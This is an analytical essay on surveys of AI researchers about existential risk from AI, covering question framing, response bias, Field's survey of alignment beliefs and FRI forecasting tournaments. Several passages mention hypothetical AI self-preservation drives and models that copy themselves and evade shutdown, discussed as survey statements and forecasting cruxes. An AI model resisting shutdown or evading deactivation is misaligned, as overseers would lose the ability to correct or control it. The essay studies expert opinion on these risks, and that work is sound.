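AI Impacts varied the wording of its question about extinction to see how much difference it made. The median estimate was 5% for the general version, 10% for a version that specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years.

The 10% is inconsistent with the first 5%, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. People often judge an event more likely when its description includes how it would happen, and that may have occurred here.

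The contradiction is smaller than it looks, though. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of a group says 10% or more. The share who did was 47% in the general version and 51% in the loss-of-control version, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the figure a newspaper would print.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of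 full automation of labour by 2116.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the 69-year gap, but the groups did go through different steps. People asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first made predictions for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates.

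The exact wording tends to get lost when others cite the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the gap as an example of framing effects, but describes the earlier milestone as machines doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That milestone is much easier to reach than doing every task, and it would make the gap far less surprising, because two different events would naturally have different dates.

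Forecasts also depend on whether a question asks for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Analysts also have to turn each person's three answers into a curve and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

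The most extreme example of a framing effect comes from an experiment outside the survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of the others. If AI researchers responded the same way, the 5% would mean very little. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%, and that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. The first reply is persuasive, but the obvious test is to show AI researchers the lightning example.

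An agree-or-disagree question gives a different impression again. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could choose either answer. AI Impacts' own survey could also supply a sceptical headline, since 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

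### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

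Dietterich is right about one of the questions on extreme outcomes. It asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. But none of the three extinction questions included that assumption, so the 5% figure doesn't depend on it. The median for "extremely bad" was also 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, a smaller share than for any of the extinction questions. If the assumption had inflated the answers, that share would more likely be larger. The comparison isn't perfect, because having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the answers.

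A broader version of the objection is that asking about extinction at all suggests it's a serious possibility. This is harder to answer. AI Impacts says that half of its respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction from AI. That may weaken the suggestion but can't remove it. Grace's main reply is that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking them. UCL's open question doesn't suggest extinction, but for the reasons above it can't detect a risk that someone takes seriously but ranks second.

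O'Donovan and colleagues make the related criticism that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. This is a fair description of the headlines but less fair to the paper, in which Grace and colleagues plot 800 individual answers side by side and emphasise how widely they differ.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He says it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. A more specific question might not have produced lower estimates, however, since the version that named loss of control as the cause had the highest median.

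Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. Grace and colleagues largely agree, and say that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts defends the survey by arguing that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that the survey disproves this. Rough guesses are good enough for that purpose, but much less useful to someone who wants to know how large the danger is.

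### Who answered

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey in 2023, and 15% answered at least one question. If people who fear AI were more likely to take part, the results would overstate researchers' fear. To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction.

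The best evidence against this worry is AI Impacts' analysis of respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced the result. It is harder to rule out the opposite problem, that people decline because they think the survey is misguided, as Dietterich did. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey why. Only 12 answered, and two of them said they expected this kind of research to do harm.

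Women also took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to take part too, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their low participation would raise the survey's estimates of those risks.

Critics have also pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of the funding went to paying respondents to reduce bias.

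The UCL survey is more open to doubts about who responded. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts the rate for the same survey at 4%. Both rates come from the same counts: of 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and 4,260 are in the final dataset (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% response rate for its own survey includes people who didn't finish, so comparing it with 4% is a little unfair. Counting only people who finished, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

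Even with a high response rate, a survey's results depend on who was invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspects that busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations, though Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because these companies publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. There is no neutral way to decide how many ethicists or company researchers to include.

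### The fourth survey and its age

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On its website, AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right because its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and UCL's had 4,260. The 2024 figures below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

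| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar (general question) | 5% | 10% |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 70% | 72% |

The doubled median will attract the most attention, but it may reflect only a small change in opinion. Across all three extinction questions, about 47% of respondents said 10% or more in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. This was enough to move the median from one round number to the next, the same jump seen between two versions of the question in 2023. The lower response rate makes it even harder to tell whether opinions changed or different people replied.

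Views on the speed of progress changed modestly between 2023 and 2024. When asked what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster in 2024, down from 39%. The share choosing the current speed rose from 27% to 29%, and the share choosing slower fell from 35% to 34%. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

These answers were about 21 months old at publication, so they are not the views of researchers in 2026. AI Impacts had been much quicker with the third survey, posting *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as a preprint about ten weeks after the fieldwork ended, though the journal version took two years. In October 2025, its *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". UCL's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), came out eight months after its fieldwork, and the paper with the 3.4% figure followed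 a year later.

The delay in publishing affects the dates most. The forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. If it has kept moving at a similar rate, the 2042 forecast was already out of date when AI Impacts published it. The delay matters less for comparisons within the survey. The gap between tasks and occupations was 56 years in 2024, so it has now appeared in all four surveys, and there's no reason to think it has since disappeared. Older forecasts also have an advantage over new ones, because people can start checking them against events.

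More recent surveys have other limitations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses answers from April and May 2026, but they come from a standing panel rather than a broad sample of authors. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Only 103 people took part, so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with no change from the 34% who preferred slower progress in 2024, and the two polls asked different questions.

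Old figures also stay in use after new ones appear. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. Exactly the same number of people answered AI Impacts' general question in October 2023, when the median was still 5%.

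## Surveys that ask experts about alignment itself

We can't infer what respondents think about alignment from AI Impacts' median of 5%. Someone may give a low probability because they doubt that AI systems will have goals of their own, think people could switch the systems off, or expect researchers to solve the problem in time. Field asked experts about beliefs like these directly to find out why their estimates differ so widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts it below 1%.

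Field started from 42 interviews with AI experts conducted by another researcher, Vael Gates. A language model extracted the main objections to worrying about AI, and Field turned the top nine into statements, some sceptical and some not. Respondents rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5.

### How the answers differ by group

Only about ten of Field's 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship, which funded the study. The table gives the average rating in each group and the share of all respondents who agreed.

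| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
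| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |

The number of safety researchers who gave these ratings was probably seven rather than "about ten". Each of their averages is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, for example), which would be a strange coincidence if the group were not seven people. If it was seven, at least five of them strongly disagreed that we can always turn AIs off, and none agreed. One more safety researcher who strongly agreed would have raised the average from 1.29 to 1.75. The industry averages are consistent with 14 people.

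The groups differ most over whether the risks are overstated and whether off-switches will work. They differ much less over whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge, which is closer to the foundational question. So an engineer who is relaxed about AI may accept the instrumental convergence argument that dangerous drives could appear, but expect people to cope with them.

Some respondents seem to have agreed with both sides of the public debate. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both statements if the same people rated both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve researchers' attention.

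In Field's table, the safety researchers' average for belief in AI moral patients is a full point higher than the academics', so Field is wrong to say that support is similar in all groups. The answers on whether existing methods can produce AGI are probably the most dated, because the paper was published in 2025 and those methods have produced much stronger systems since.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

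Field finds that certain answers tend to go together. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" think that it will develop drives for self-preservation and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. They compare future AI to a new species rather than to software. Respondents who said we should never build AGI rated the statement about off-switches 1.8 on average, while those who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4.

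Field connects this with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches to AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start from the faults of existing systems and consider which will get worse, while those who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for today's. On this view, the two groups can disagree about off-switches because they have different systems in mind.

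That explanation is plausible, but Field's evidence for two separate camps is weaker than it seems. The clusters come from a diagram that links two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because the diagram groups statements rather than respondents, it could look the same if respondents ranged continuously from relaxed to worried, with most of them somewhere in the middle.

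The spread of answers also doesn't show whether respondents disagreed with each other or were mostly unsure. On whether future AIs will be tools without goals, the standard deviation was 1.07. It would have been about 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, so the sample wasn't split between extremes. But two moderate camps, one agreeing and one disagreeing, would give about 1, and so could one large group of mostly unsure people. Telling these apart would require seeing how each person answered all the statements.

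### Whether sceptics have missed the arguments

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If so, the disagreement among experts is less serious than it looks, because some of it would disappear if they had all read the research.

Some of the results fit this. Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern is similar for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

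But the paper's abstract overstates how little respondents knew. According to the abstract, only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, plus anyone in the 63% who recognised the name. A journalist who relied on the abstract could wrongly report that four in five AI experts had never heard of a central idea in AI safety, when the share in this survey was at most 63%.

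People can also know an argument or a method without knowing its name. Just over half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, though most had little or no familiarity with the name for the argument that predicts them. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", though many of them presumably do it in their work. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data.

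The relationship between familiarity and concern is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence has a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view (the square of the correlation). Field nevertheless calls the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern strong in the conclusion.

The cause of the correlation isn't clear either. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers also contribute to the correlation, since knowing the terms and worrying about the risks are part of their job. Roughly 20 to 25 respondents knew "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, so the 15% of them who agreed that we can always turn AIs off were only three or four people. None of the seven safety researchers agreed. If all seven were in this group, then a little over 20% of the others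 in it agreed, which is still well below 41% but shrinks the gap by about a quarter.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether reading changes minds. Respondents read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was an ordinary news story from *WIRED* that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

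This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes is also too short to learn a research literature. The written comments may be more revealing. One respondent argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate things, and that current language models have no motives of their own. Another complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a trend on a graph. Both respondents had understood what they were rejecting, though their objections may be mistaken.

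People who hear the arguments at greater length sometimes change their minds. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before taking audience questions.

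Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer, chosen from seven ranges, rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

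The newcomers behaved as Field's hypothesis predicts, at least during the event with Soares. But the hypothesis also predicts that people who already knew the arguments would arrive more worried than people who didn't, and there was no significant difference. By the end, people with more prior knowledge tended to give lower estimates than those with less. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it may not resemble Field's sample, let alone AI researchers in general.

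A change of mind also doesn't show that the argument was good. A skilled sceptic might have moved the same newcomers in the opposite direction. A more informative study would give AI researchers the best case for each side, in random order and with time to study it, and ask for their views again some months later. If most sceptics who had mastered the arguments stayed sceptical, it would be hard to keep attributing their scepticism to unfamiliarity.

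### Whose opinion should count

The case for giving specialists more weight is that expertise is narrow. Someone who improves image recognition may never have thought about whether a capable system would resist shutdown. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who aren't necessarily experts in cybersecurity. But some questions about alignment depend on how machine learning works in practice, and the safety researchers Field surveyed were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with its harder technical concepts.

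The usual objection is that safety researchers are self-selected, since someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to work on AI safety. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x risk AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people attending a 2026 summit on existential security. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. A commenter on the survey raises the self-selection objection and adds that people who worry about AI's present harms, but don't expect AGI soon, often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

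The AI ethics and AI safety communities can be surprisingly separate. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes how the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Only months before a talk he gave in late 2022, Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

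Neither group is neutral, because self-selection affects AI researchers too, in the other direction. Kestin and Soares point out that AI researchers may give low estimates because people who expect AI to kill everyone are probably less keen than others to build it.

Self-selection makes safety researchers' agreement with one another weak evidence, however good their individual arguments may be, but it doesn't make them wrong, either. Some of the people convinced by the arguments for danger will go into AI safety whether those arguments are sound or merely persuasive, so a poll of safety researchers would look similar in both cases.

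The choice of experts can reverse a result. In Field's whole sample, the average response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13, which is slight agreement. If safety researchers, academics and industry each counted for a third, it would be 2.80, which is slight disagreement. With safety researchers alone, it would be 1.57. None of these is the "correct" average, and reporting the groups separately, with the size of each, is more informative.

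*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a similar gap in an earlier survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran from 2012 to 2014. People in the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people doing ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

### Disagreement among the specialists

A survey restricted to people who work on AI risk still found wide disagreement. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger asked roughly 117 of them how likely it was that AI systems would make the future drastically worse than it could have been by not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median of the 44 responses was 30%, but answers ranged from 2% or less to at least 96%.

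The few respondents who said they worked at MIRI, as Bensinger did, had a median of 70%, while the median at OpenAI was 26%. Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a disaster caused by unsolved technical problems. On a similar question in the survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did, so even someone inside the field had misjudged what colleagues thought.

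In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed 135 people from a similar population and got 75 responses. The respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was only 10%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a copy of Bensinger's post on another forum, people behind both surveys tried to work out why the median was so low.

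MIRI staff made up about 19% of Bensinger's respondents who gave an employer, and about 2% of those in the other survey. This can't fully explain the gap between the surveys' results, because Bensinger's median was still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and people who gave no employer. The answer format may also have contributed. Bensinger let people write any number, while the other survey offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer seem more normal.

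Clarke and his co-authors mainly wanted to know how AI would cause a catastrophe, if it did. They described five scenarios and asked respondents to divide 100% among these and "other". The medians for the five were all between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers varied widely. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one person, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The "other" category had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the alternatives that respondents described had never appeared in print.

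Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered the probability they gave to a scenario named after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which AI abilities take off quickly. Both surveys are now dated, since they predate ChatGPT and the large growth of the field that followed it.

More recent surveys have asked specialists about the research itself. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, collected for AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment work. Respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree" when asked whether current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives.

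Specialists agree much more about what AI companies should do now. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI labs, academia and civil society about 50 proposed practices. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every practice. Support for several, including dangerous-capability tests and outside audits before release, reached 98%. Experts can hold different theories of AI's goals and still want companies to test for dangerous behaviour.

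In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they asked which technical research deserves funding. From a list of 105 research areas, respondents rated the ones they knew on whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Respondents agreed most about evaluating, monitoring and detecting dangerous abilities. These areas also tended to score well, and four of the five with the least disagreement were among the 15 most promising.

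Respondents disagreed most about how to build safety mechanisms, including security for hardware and infrastructure. They also disagreed about several areas of foundational research, particularly whether funding them would achieve anything. This resembles the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who agree that alignment matters but disagree about how hard it is. "Eliciting latent knowledge", the theoretical problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, averaged 4.25 out of 5 for importance but only 3.25 for the chance of progress.

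The scores for individual areas warrant a lot of caution. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area. Each area got about five ratings on average, and 29 areas got too few to analyse. The top-ranked area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored a perfect 5 for importance, but only three people rated it. Respondents also chose which areas to rate according to their expertise, so some were probably judging the importance of their own work.

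## Forecasting tournaments: whether discussion brings agreement

If sceptics doubt the risk from AI mainly because they don't know the research, as Field suggests, experts should agree more once they exchange arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested this twice by paying people to argue with each other for weeks, and the two sides stayed far apart both times.

### The tournament of 2022

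The first test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. Most such evidence comes from questions that resolve within two years, so nobody knows how far the skill extends to forecasts about AI in 2100.

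Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, partly in teams that mixed specialists with superforecasters. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, so FRI also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't close the gap between AI experts and superforecasters, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. After the discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

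In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post about the result on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI risk. He doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough to absorb them. Participants who were worried about AI may have been unprepared too. One admitted to having mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and so had no answer ready for them.

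### Eight weeks of argument about AI

FRI designed its second study partly to test these explanations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 22 people spent April and May 2023 on the question of whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

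The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view before they looked for evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

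| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but much of the movement had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI risk. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

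The medians also make the two groups look more uniform than they were. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The sceptics' highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, participants named the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for lower estimates and the difficulty of alignment as a reason for higher ones. Some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them, and some kinds of understanding may take longer than eight weeks to reach.

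This is good evidence that Alexander's explanation is wrong for these 22 people. It is much weaker evidence about AI researchers in general, because FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already taken part in the tournament without being persuaded. By contrast, the newcomers at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event changed their estimates within an evening.

Researchers in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. One said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds, but FRI's participants couldn't run a study like that on an event in 2100.

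### What the two sides disagreed about

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to become powerful. The median probability they gave to AI outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The groups were also fairly close on the much broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being in the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

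They disagreed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond to the danger. The chance that people in remote places would survive explains only a little of the disagreement about extinction. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median was still 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics.

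Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics wanted to see real examples. This difference fits Steinhardt's distinction between philosophical and engineering approaches.

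"Sceptic" is a slightly misleading label for these people. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Reporting their median of 0.12% as a sign that they weren't worried would misrepresent at least some of them.

### How much a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger claim. FRI and the participants proposed about 250 cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer on four.

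FRI scored each question in two ways. The first, value of information, measures how much one person should expect to learn from the answer. Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. On average, she expects her estimate to change by 35% × 8 + 65% × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points.

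The best possible question would work like a crystal ball, showing Alice whether the catastrophe will happen. It would change her forecast by 32 percentage points on average, so the question about shutdown seems to be worth about 17% of a crystal ball. FRI uses a logarithmic scale, because it considers a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the same question is worth 2%. FRI's finding that at least half the people in each group had a crux worth 5–10% of a crystal ball therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale.

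The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer. The best crux on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. FRI illustrates it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael, whose result was the median of all 121 possible pairs.

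| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

FRI combines their two forecasts into a 22% chance of "yes". The expected gap is then 22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. FRI's logarithmic version gives a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35%, so resolving one of the strongest cruxes anyone found would remove, on average, about a twentieth of the disagreement.

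The table also shows that proof of dangerous abilities would push these two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would come closer only if the answer were "no", because Yael would then worry less. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap stays at 22.7 (31.5% × 30.3 + 68.5% × 19.2). It shrinks in FRI's calculation because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely. A useful crux is therefore a question that the two sides would answer differently today but would interpret the same way once they knew the answer.

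Blake is less responsive than most of the sceptics. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Sceptics can't consistently expect to change their minds much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or more, because a higher chance would imply a higher present estimate. The concerned group has much more room to move, so this limit doesn't fully explain why the cruxes were so weak. The answers may come too early, since 2030 is a long way from 2100. FRI also tested the cruxes one at a time, so we don't know how much several surprises together would change people's estimates.

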